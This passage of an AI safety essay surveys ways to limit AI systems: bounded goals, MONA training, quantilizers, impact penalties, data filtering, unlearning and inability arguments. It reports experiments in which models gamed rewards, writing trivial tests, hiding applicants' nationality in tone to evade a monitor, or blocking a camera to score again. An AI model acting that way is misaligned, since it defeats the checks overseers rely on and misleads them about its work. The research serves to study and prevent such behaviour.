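A goal can also be limited to certain parts of the world. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. His example comes from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. A goal with all three limits would give the broomstick a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise.

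| Bound | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The score cannot exceed 1 | Any reward for a fuller cauldron or a second one | A reward for being surer that the cauldron is full |
| Only events before 1 p.m. count | Any reward for plans that pay off later | Anything the broomstick can do by 1 p.m., including damage that appears afterwards |
| Only the cauldron counts | Any reward for changing the rest of the workshop | The use of everything else in the workshop as a means |

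Even if its score is capped once the cauldron is full, the broomstick may still flood the workshop. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick might be only 99% sure that it is, because its camera or memory could be faulty. Another bucket might raise the probability to 99.9%, and one more to 99.99%. A system that maximises its expected score prefers to pour each one, because the probability never quite reaches 1. In the same way, a capable system with a capped score has a reason to seize resources for spare computers, guards and backup power supplies.

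Penalizing effort, as in Drexler's formula, would help. If the penalty were 0.002 points per bucket, only the first extra bucket would be worth pouring. But the penalty has to cover everything the system might use, including other people's property.

Yudkowsky suggests a different rule, under which the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Researchers call such a system a satisficer, and it gains nothing from further effort once a plan is good enough. However, flooding the workshop also meets the 95% threshold, and the rule provides no way to choose among acceptable plans. Yudkowsky also points out that every process inside the system needs a similar limit. For example, a subroutine that freed as much memory as possible would have an unlimited goal of its own.

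He therefore treats bounded goals as only one part of a larger design. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited jobs for its users, and lists further problems its developers would have to solve. One is mild optimisation. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system that is asked to paint a car pink and stops once it has done so, without trying to make tiny improvements to its score. Another is low impact, which means doing the job with few side effects.

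Shah's time limit is more useful than a cap because it removes the reward for slow plans to gain power. Its protection depends on how fast the system works and what it can access. The money-making system that bets against a share and then crashes a power grid might need only an afternoon. The limit must also apply to the events that affect the score, because the cancer planner stops after an hour but its score depends on what happens in 2060.

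### Training one step at a time

Developers rarely write a utility function into a modern system. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Ordinarily, the reward for an action includes what comes later. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for three successive steps, training adjusts the first action to increase

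r₁ + r₂ + r₃

Later rewards often count for slightly less, but they still affect the first action. This is how a system learns to plan, and also how it can learn to prepare a trick at one step that earns reward at a later one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this connection. Shah is the senior author, and the team works at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each action to increase only

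immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn to do things that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea.

In the first test, a language model received a written request for a program. It wrote a set of tests for the program and then the program itself. An AI rater rewarded the model for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. The model's reward for the program depended on how many of those tests the program passed.

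Suppose the rater gives 0.8 to both a demanding set of tests and an easy set, and the model's program would pass 60% of the demanding tests and all the easy ones. With ordinary training, writing demanding tests gets a total reward of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and writing easy ones gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so the model learns to write easy tests. With MONA, only the rater's score counts for this step, so both sets get 0.8 and the model has no reason to prefer the easy one. But if the rater scored easy tests even slightly higher, the model would learn to write them under MONA too.

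The experiment's results largely matched this calculation. Both models received the same rewards at each step. The model with ordinary training wrote correct but trivial tests, scored well on them, and did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

The second test concerned loan applications. A model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

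Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt as low relative to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

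The third test was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box. With longer planning horizons, performance tended to improve, but the agent was also more likely to learn to block the camera.

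### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, since an overseer would have seen no reason to approve it. They consider this loss acceptable where people cannot score outcomes reliably. In January 2025, however, they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

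The method also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming test, a model could write code that recognises each test case and prints the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. A MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand, which limits how much the overseer can learn from results. Showing the overseer what happens next might improve its estimates, but it can also give the model something to exploit. In the loan test, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone.

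*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. Using the original team's released data, Heath confirmed that an agent with ordinary training used the camera trick 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model trained to predict whether an action would lead to good behaviour or to the trick. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

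This is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. The agent in that run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath's overseer had also learned from examples of the trick, whereas MONA is appealing mainly because it should work against tricks nobody has thought of.

MONA is more convincing as a training method than as a guarantee that the resulting service is safe. It removes one reason for a system to learn long-term schemes, but it does not remove goals or habits that a general-purpose model may already have from earlier training.

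### Quantilizers

Another way to weaken optimisation is to make the system choose less ambitiously. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a more precise version of satisficing. The designers start with a probability distribution they trust over possible actions, such as how likely a skilled person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities from the trusted distribution.

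Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer never picks actions outside the best fraction. Those inside it together have probability q under D, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. Its probability P(a) of choosing any action therefore satisfies

P(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which may be zero but not negative. Nobody needs to know what the harmful actions are. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

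expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

If one in a million of the trusted actions would be catastrophic and q is 0.01, the probability that the quantilizer causes a catastrophe is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000.

In the committee example, about ten of the ten million plans are harmful but so appealing that a maximiser would choose one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick at random from the best 100,000 plans, so it would choose a harmful one about one time in 10,000. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same bound on harm achieves a higher expected score.

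One objection to satisficers is that they might meet their target by building a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer will rarely do this if a skilled person would almost never do it.

Quantilization makes a system less powerful. Picking from the top 1% amounts to less than seven bits of optimisation, by the measure Hubinger and colleagues use. A quantilizer based on a competent engineer would produce roughly the best of a hundred designs by that engineer. That may be enough for a bridge, but it will not produce a cure that no researcher would find in a hundred attempts.

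### When the choices add up

The bound above is for one choice, and most services make many. If a system quantilizes each of T choices independently, it can make any particular sequence of actions up to

(1/q)ᵀ

times as likely as the trusted distribution would. Suppose that people who make these choices would stumble on a catastrophic combination once in a million attempts. With q = 0.01, the bound is one in 10,000 for a single choice and one in 100 for two. For three choices it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

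Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. People buy and sell about equally often, so no rule for choosing between the two could make either more than twice as likely as usual. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the result as software after a million trades, the trades could encode a dangerous AI even though each one was ordinary.

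Nobody would build that arrangement deliberately, and the bound is much better when each choice carries its own separate risk. The total expected harm then stays within 1/q times the usual amount, however many choices there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, by Vanessa Kosoy, extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions under an assumption of this kind, and proves that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently. The assumption is reasonable for a service that sorts parcels, but less so for a long conversation, where one remark can prepare the listener for the next.

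A system could also quantilize the whole sequence as a single choice, which keeps the bound at 1/q but leaves very little room to improve on people. A total factor of 100, spread evenly over 100 steps, allows each action to become only about 5% more likely.

### Which actions can designers trust?

A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. If that distribution gives every available option equal weight, nothing steers the quantilizer towards ordinary behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes such quantilizers in its formal results on power-seeking.

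In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) split an action's true value into the score that designers write down and a hidden part that they leave out. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee when the hidden part can be very bad but not very good. If it can also be very good, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

For example, suppose that half of a counsellor's suggestions each do 1,000 points of hidden good and half each do 1,000 points of hidden harm. The average is zero, so the suggestions look harmless overall. If the harmful ones score slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will make only those. This doubles the harm, as the bound allows, and eliminates all the good that offset it.

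Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One was a pinball game in which a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Another rewarded a car for moving to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish. The third rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel. In all three, the quantilizers did better at the real aim than systems trained to maximise the score.

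Quantilizers did less well against simple imitation of people. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task. The trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, which may partly explain the disappointing results.

In an earlier post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey argued that broad autonomous tasks probably have hidden effects, both good and bad, because their consequences spread widely. He thought imitation would be theoretically safe for these tasks but would produce a system that works faster than people without thinking better. He left open whether quantilizers suit any really important task.

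### Penalties for side effects

Low-impact designs leave the search alone and penalise changes to the world. Arbital's *Low impact* explains the attraction. A list of all the things an AI must not disturb would be very long and would depend on human values, whereas "have few side effects" might be a simple idea that a system could learn. The basic proposal is to choose a plan by

value of the task − penalty × expected distance between the world with the plan and the world if the AI does nothing

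In a 2017 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested measuring that distance with a very long list of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Taking over the world would change many of them.

Suppose somebody asks a system that is penalized for large effects to cure cancer. A successful cure lowers the death rate, so the system could reduce its penalty by killing as many people as the cure saves. Arbital calls this an offsetting action. The system might also take control of people and the weather to keep everything as it would have been if it had done nothing.

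The opposite failure occurs in chaotic systems. Almost anything the AI does will eventually change the weather everywhere. If the measure already counts that as the maximum impact, causing a hurricane on purpose adds no further penalty. Armstrong has suggested counting only effects that the system can predict. The measure would then penalize a deliberate hurricane, but it might not penalize releasing a poison if the system could not predict whom it would hurt.

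Armstrong noticed another problem, which matters particularly in a world of services. Two systems might have the same job, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can correctly predict that the other would do the work if it did nothing, so each calculates that its own impact is close to zero, even though together they may change a great deal. Thousands of services running on copies of the same model could all be in this position.

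Developers could try to exempt the effects they want from the impact measure, such as patients noticing that they are well. But they cannot exempt every consequence of success. If a system paints cars using self-replicating machinery, the spread of that machinery is also a consequence of the paint job. To separate the two cases, someone has to specify which consequences are welcome, which is what measuring impact was meant to avoid.

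A more modest use of the measure seems promising, in which the system lists a plan's largest effects and asks people about them before it acts. This resembles Drexler's suggestion that a model should refer a question to a person when it predicts that people will care about the answer. The measure would only need to detect large effects, not tell good ones from bad.

### Limits on an adviser about values

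All these limits work best when people can recognise a good result soon after the system delivers it, or have a record of acceptable behaviour to draw on. Value clarification and persuasion support offer neither. Suppose the woman choosing a care home for her father talks to an AI assistant every week for a year. It may not be clear whether the assistant helped her until long after her father has moved.

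A deadline is hard to set here. Scoring the assistant at the end of each conversation leaves out regrets the user has three years later, but waiting three years gives the assistant that long to influence what she will eventually say about it. A cap is easier to apply. Developers could stop rewarding a companion chatbot like XiaoIce for conversation beyond 20 minutes a day. This would remove the reward for holding a lonely person's attention all evening, though it would not make those 20 minutes any better for the person.

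MONA would give the daughter some protection. Ordinary training on her weekly ratings could reward the assistant for lowering her expectations in January, because she would then be easier to please for the rest of the year. With MONA, February's ratings don't affect the reward for January's conversation. This partly answers Dai's worry that repeated questions might gradually corrupt a user's values, at least where the assistant would otherwise have learned to corrupt them for reward.

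Someone still has to give the approval. Experienced social workers could probably judge whether a question about care homes was fair and useful, but nobody has the experience needed to judge actions involving the creatures in the game. Developers also couldn't just train the overseer on how earlier clients felt years later, because approval based on outcomes would reward the assistant for shaping those feelings. If the daughter gives the approval herself, the assistant can still win it in a single step by flattering her.

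Short horizons and mild optimisation do even less to restrain a system that persuades people. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbot sent the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. Choosing the best of 12 drafts can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely as it would be without selection, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/12. This selection made a small model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Over ten turns, the bound for a particular sequence of replies would be 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, which is too high to give useful protection against a manipulative conversation.

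A quantilizer for value clarification would need a trusted distribution of advice about values. Developers could use what counsellors, friends or clergy say, but nobody knows how often such advice leaves people worse off. If it did so once in 100 cases, the bound with q = 0.01 would permit harm every time. Advice about values can also be extremely good or extremely bad for someone, and Carey found that only imitation has a guarantee in that situation. An assistant that imitated a good counsellor could still be valuable, because most people have no counsellor to ask. It would be little help with questions that counsellors have never faced.

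Impact penalties conflict with the purpose of both services, which is to change what people think or do. An assistant that minimised its effect on the daughter would steer her towards whatever she would have decided without it. If developers measured the impact of a warden, which warns people about a manipulative adviser, against the same conversation without a warden, it would minimise its impact by staying silent and letting the manipulation succeed. If they measured it against no conversation at all, the warden would make the listener ignore everything the adviser says, including good advice.

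## Can a model's knowledge and skills be confined to one domain?

Developers can limit what a system learns instead of changing its goal. A Go program cannot plan a burglary because its training included nothing about houses. A model that had learned only protein chemistry, or only Python, might be safe for the same reason. Most services now run on general-purpose models that keep whatever they have learned, although Drexler expected optimisation to strip services of abilities they did not need. Developers therefore have to keep unwanted knowledge out or remove it afterwards, and there are four main ways to try.

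| Method | What developers do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-only training | Train a new network only on examples from the domain | Enough examples, and a skill the network can learn from them alone |
| Data filtering | Take a broad training set, discard material on a dangerous subject, then train as usual | Being able to recognise the material, and training from the beginning |
| Pruning or unlearning | Delete parts of a finished general model, or train it further to fail at chosen tasks | Skills that can be separated from one another |
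| Distillation | Train a second network, the student, to copy a general model's outputs on chosen material | A good general model to act as teacher |

### Skills that depend on broad training

The simplest method is to train a model only on data from its domain, and this often works. AlphaZero learned chess from games of chess, and a self-driving car doesn't need training on unrelated text such as novels. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for cases where this method fails.

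The experiment used an artificial puzzle in which a network is given a row of 64 ones and zeros and four switches. Each switch corresponds to four positions in the row, and the network has to learn which ones. When only one switch is on, the answer is whether its four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, the answer depends on all 16 positions together.

The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-position puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the four-position puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-position puzzle, typically within 200 million examples. A network can learn the four small puzzles separately and then combine the answers. With the large puzzle alone, partial progress doesn't improve accuracy, since a network that tracks 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss.

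Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know how many real skills work this way. Judging an unprecedented technology could well be one of them. If that judgement depends on simpler skills from economics, psychology and law, the training set has to cover those subjects too, which makes it hardly narrow.

### Cutting a skill out of a general model

The alternative is to train a model broadly and then narrow it, for example by pruning. Researchers switch off each small component in turn and measure how much worse the model gets at the task they want to keep. They delete the components that matter least, then train the model briefly on that task to recover lost performance.

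A model is harder to confine to one domain when its skills share parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then pruned them to keep only one skill, and often found the two entangled. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training could bring back some of the other one. The degree of entanglement varied a great deal between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

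In these small networks, one remedy was to train the network further on the wanted puzzles before pruning, with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer components. The researchers could then prune harder without the unwanted skill coming back. Another approach, called gradient routing, separates the knowledge during training. Text on a chosen subject changes only certain parts of the network, so developers can delete those parts later.

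Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with distillation as a way to make small specialists. For a network that only had to recognise even handwritten digits, pruning reached 97% accuracy with less data than distillation or training from scratch. Among networks with fewer than 25 units in their hidden layers, only pruned ones reached that accuracy consistently. Similarly, for Python code, pruning a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was more efficient than distilling a new one from a model with eight billion.

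In the Python test, deleting components at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, once the model had some further training. The method had evidently not isolated a set of components specific to Python. The results are good evidence that a small specialist can be made from a large generalist with little compute. But the researchers did not check whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills, so the results leave open whether such a specialist is narrow in the way that safety would require.

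They end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or gets its abilities from a single general method of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want to a narrow service. Otherwise, a specialist as strong as the generalist may need the general method too.

### Suppressed skills and missing skills

Unlearning starts from two sets of examples, one of the skills to keep and one of the skill to remove. Developers train the model to keep doing well on the first set and to do badly on the second. One version trains it to give every possible next word the same probability whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

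A model can stop displaying a skill and still have it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) demonstrates this with small language models trained on both English and Korean. The researchers trained a bilingual model to imitate one trained only on English, until their outputs were practically identical and the bilingual model behaved as if it had never seen Korean. But when both were then trained on some Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster.

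A network with random starting values was then trained to imitate the same English-only model. This student learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. So two models can give the same answers to every test question but differ greatly in how quickly they learn a new skill.

In practice developers don't have a perfect English-only model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. A fresh student copied its behaviour on English and left most of the hidden Korean behind. Training a student from scratch is expensive, however. Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged student's parameters are

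(1 − α) × old parameters + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage makes the removed skill harder to recover, but the repair takes longer.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as models retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing power of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The results were weaker on a more realistic test, in which the researchers removed weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose model. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by 4.88%. The researchers think this was partly because they could run only a very short repair, using text equal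 to 0.015% of the original training data.

These findings are compatible with Michaud's preference for pruning because the two teams had different goals. A pruned network keeps parts of the original network, which makes it quick to retrain for the wanted skill. Those parts can also help someone recover the skill that developers wanted to remove.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of removal, since the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

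The team began with about 24,000 papers on such subjects and had a language model extract a list of terms from them. A program then searched the whole training set for these terms, and more than 90% of the documents passed. In the stricter version, the team discarded all the others, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored many of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

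The team measured the result with a multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so the team removed items that models could guess correctly without reading the question. They also used a version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

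The ignorance was also fairly durable. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Those safeguards wore off quickly even with training on unrelated text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is still not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run more. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training material. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create. They also tried teaching models false facts about the dangerous subjects, but this did not clearly improve on filtering.

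After filtering, the models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied with the question, and no improvement in the filter would prevent this. None of the combinations of safeguards the team tested withstood every attack. These weaknesses matter less when a person already has the information, because that person gains less from the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information, by giving vetted scientists a reference library that other users cannot open.

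It is less clear whether the results would hold for today's leading models. O'Brien's models were small and far from the best of their size. A model with stronger general reasoning could infer some of the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology, so its developers could rely less on leaving a subject out of its training.

### Drexler's limits at the boundary

Drexler thinks that inference has limits. For example, nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from physics without any knowledge of language. He argues that developers can therefore control a system whose inner workings they don't understand by controlling the information that goes into it. A system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and it cannot pass that information to another system, however the two communicate.

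He suggests a similar way to shape abilities. If developers give a system an efficient outside tool, such as a physics simulator, and optimise the whole hard enough, the system will not develop a simulator of its own. It will have to call the tool whenever it needs physics, and people can see the call. A service that organises food production would normally call on others for cooking and delivery, so if it began calling one that makes nerve poisons, that should set off an alarm.

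Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had proposed a more radical separation, between the ability to learn and the knowledge acquired by learning. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something. "Distillation" here means compression, rather than the training of a student on a teacher's outputs. The proposal assumes that AI systems can already write better AI systems, and it has four steps:

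1. A capable AI system gets the job of writing the smallest system that can still learn well when taught.
2. Vocabulary, history and the facts of biology take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner leaves them out. Detailed plans for acting in the world depend on such facts, so they drop out too.
3. Developers make copies of this nearly empty learner and teach each one a measured amount about a single field, such as aircraft design.
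4. They can compress each specialist again, so that it keeps its skill but can no longer learn. They can also restart it from a saved state after every job, so that nothing it sees along the way accumulates.

As evidence that a model's knowledge can be confined to one domain, Drexler cites human infants, who can learn any language but start without knowing a word of one. This is a fair point about what is possible, but the strongest AI reasoners so far have learned from enormous amounts of text about people and the world, and nobody has shown how to keep their reasoning while discarding most of that content. Drexler also acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge of the world, and that specialist systems that are safe on their own could be risky when combined.

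### A scientist that knows nothing about people

Evan Hubinger has analysed a proposal called STEM AI, which would confine a powerful system to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train the system entirely on problems in these fields, in a sandbox with no information about people. They would inspect its internal workings to check that it never considered anything outside the sandbox. Such a system might cure diseases, and would be much worse at deceiving people because it would have no model of how they think.

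Hubinger thinks STEM AI might design another AI that does consider the outside world. He also thinks it would be of little use for AI safety research, which has to deal with what people want. He therefore worries that STEM AI could speed up dangerous technology, including more advanced AI, without making it safer. This resembles Dai's ordering argument, since STEM AI could not do the jobs that Dai thought would protect people.

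### Narrow training with a broad effect

Filtering training data has worked much better on knowledge than on tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick than models trained with it. The researchers suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can catch most of those documents, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts.

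Tendencies learned from a narrow set of examples can also spread to other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o became hostile on unrelated subjects after they trained it on insecure code. They also saw this emergent misalignment in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already specialised for programming. Training on secure code did not produce it, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, so programming examples in general were not the cause.

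Researchers suggest in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour everywhere. But how it spreads remains unclear, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues have since proposed part of an answer. According to Intelligibberish's summary, *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a model that becomes generally harmful fits the training examples better than one that becomes harmful only in the narrow task, and small disturbances are less likely to undo the change. Intuitively, "give harmful answers" is a simpler change than "give harmful answers about this subject and stay helpful about everything else". The researchers could produce the narrow version only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

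Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to avoid the effect by changing the training schedule. They did not find a good alternative that taught the model the task equally well and left it better behaved. They also found that training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated questions. However, the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

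Most narrow training sets contain nothing like deliberately insecure code, and there is little reason to expect a model trained on honest translations to become hostile. But training on one subject can still affect how a model behaves in others, so a developer who adapts a general model to one job has to test its behavior in other jobs too.

### Arguing that a system is incapable

If developers manage to confine a model, they can use this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Specifically, they can make an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause a certain harm even if someone wanted it to. This kind of argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model's tendencies. For example, even a hostile model can't design a toxin if it knows no chemistry.

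Suppose a company adapts a general model to plan delivery routes and wants to show that it cannot help anyone break into computer networks. The argument might go as follows:

1. The company lists the abilities that a serious break-in would require.
2. It chooses tests of those abilities that are easier than a real break-in, so that a system that fails them would almost certainly fail at the real thing.
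3. Skilled people try to make the model pass, using good prompts, suitable tools and further training.
4. The model fails by a wide margin, and nothing it can reach in normal use, such as a search engine or another service, supplies what it lacks.
5. The company repeats the work whenever it changes the model or its tools.

The strength of the argument depends on the third step. A model that has only been through ordinary unlearning might fail every test, then pass them after a little retraining. Lee's experiment suggests comparing how quickly the company's model learns the skill with how quickly a model that never had it would. If the company's model learns no faster, the skill is probably missing and not just hidden. O'Brien and colleagues report that several researchers regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a skill is missing. They also warn that a better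 attempt might succeed where earlier ones failed.

Drexler's services would make the fifth step easier, because a system that stays fixed between releases doesn't need a new argument every day, but they would make the fourth harder, because each service can call on many others. The whole approach gets less useful as general models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce weapons. It could therefore no longer rely on the model's inability, and it added stricter protections as a precaution.

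### What could a value-clarifying service do without?

The assistant that helps a woman choose a care home for her father needs some medical knowledge, but not advanced virology or the ability to break into computers. The results on filtering suggest that developers could leave out such subjects without losing much else. Nobody could then use the assistant as a technical adviser for an attack. But Dai feared that AI would corrupt people's values, and preventing that by limiting knowledge would require developers to remove some of the assistant's knowledge of people.

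In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give several reasons for building AI systems without models of humans. One is that people can judge such a system's work more reliably. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network, and the engineers who review the design think it looks excellent. If the system has no model of human judgement, the design probably is good. Otherwise, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is fair evidence of what a pupil knows if she has studied the subject, but less so if she has studied past papers and may only have learned how to pass.

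They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them, so a small mistake in building the first could produce the second. The worst outcomes would require the system to know what people care about, so a faulty system that knows only abstract puzzles could not aim at what people fear most.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is difficult to do without models of humans. Even the description of a transport network task contains information about the people who have to use the network, and puzzles contain information about whoever set them. A system must also understand people fairly well to have a good idea of what they want done, so removing that understanding limits how useful the system can be.

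Value clarification is an extreme case, because people are its subject. How much developers could leave out depends on the kind of help:

| Help for the daughter | What the service must know about people | What it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Infer from her searches that she wants a home nearby | How people search and travel | Nearly everything else, including how people feel about their parents |
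| Interview her and summarise values she already holds | How people talk about family, illness and duty | Dangerous technical subjects, and most facts about how people change their minds |
| Help her judge whether guilt is a good reason to look after him herself | When guilt is a good guide, when it misleads, and what others have argued about it | Dangerous technical subjects |

The assistant in the third kind of service needs to know how manipulation works so that it can notice when a care home's manager is playing on the daughter's guilt. An account of how guilt distorts decisions is equally useful for correcting the distortion and for exploiting it. Developers would therefore struggle to remove only the techniques of manipulation, for example by filtering out sales manuals and propaganda. If the findings on toxic text carry over, a model trained without examples of manipulation might also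 be easier to use for it.

They could limit what the assistant knows about *her* instead. With Drexler's restarts, it would begin every conversation from the same saved state, so it could not carry out a plan to change her mind over several months. This would protect her, but only partly. Personal information made little difference to how persuasive Hackenburg's chatbots were, so an assistant without any could still sway her within one conversation. The daughter would also have to explain her situation every week. With no record of her answer, the assistant might keep asking whether she really objected to the home's rules.

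A third possibility is to divide the knowledge between components. The Habermas Machine uses one model to write statements and another to predict how people will rank them, so developers could restrict or inspect each model separately. But the system as a whole still has both abilities when it uses the predictions to choose among drafts.

An inability argument would therefore be very hard to make for this service. Even the small Llama model in Hackenburg's experiments could change people's opinions before it was trained in persuasion. A system fluent enough to interview the daughter about her father can almost certainly influence what she decides, so its developers would have to show that it does not use that ability against her.

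## Can a system reason broadly without acting as an agent?

An assistant that helps people with their values needs to understand people, so its developers can't make it safe by removing that understanding. They could instead give it broad knowledge and strong reasoning, but no goals of its own and no way to act except by answering questions.

Machine translation, Drexler's example, suggests that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform only a bounded task. Developers have good reason to teach a translation system more about motives, sports, history and technical subjects. Google's multilingual system encoded a sentence in much the same way whatever its language, so it already represented meaning to some degree. Yet it only turned one piece of text into another. Training examples and scoring were enough to keep it to that task, without a formal definition of translation.

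Drexler expects a system that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from training on mathematics, so strict barriers between subjects would make its translations worse. He thinks other tasks, from driving cars to planning a city's transport, could also combine broad knowledge with a firm limit on the task. He leaves open how many tasks are like this, but the unbounded money-making system he describes is not one of them.

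### From translation to advice

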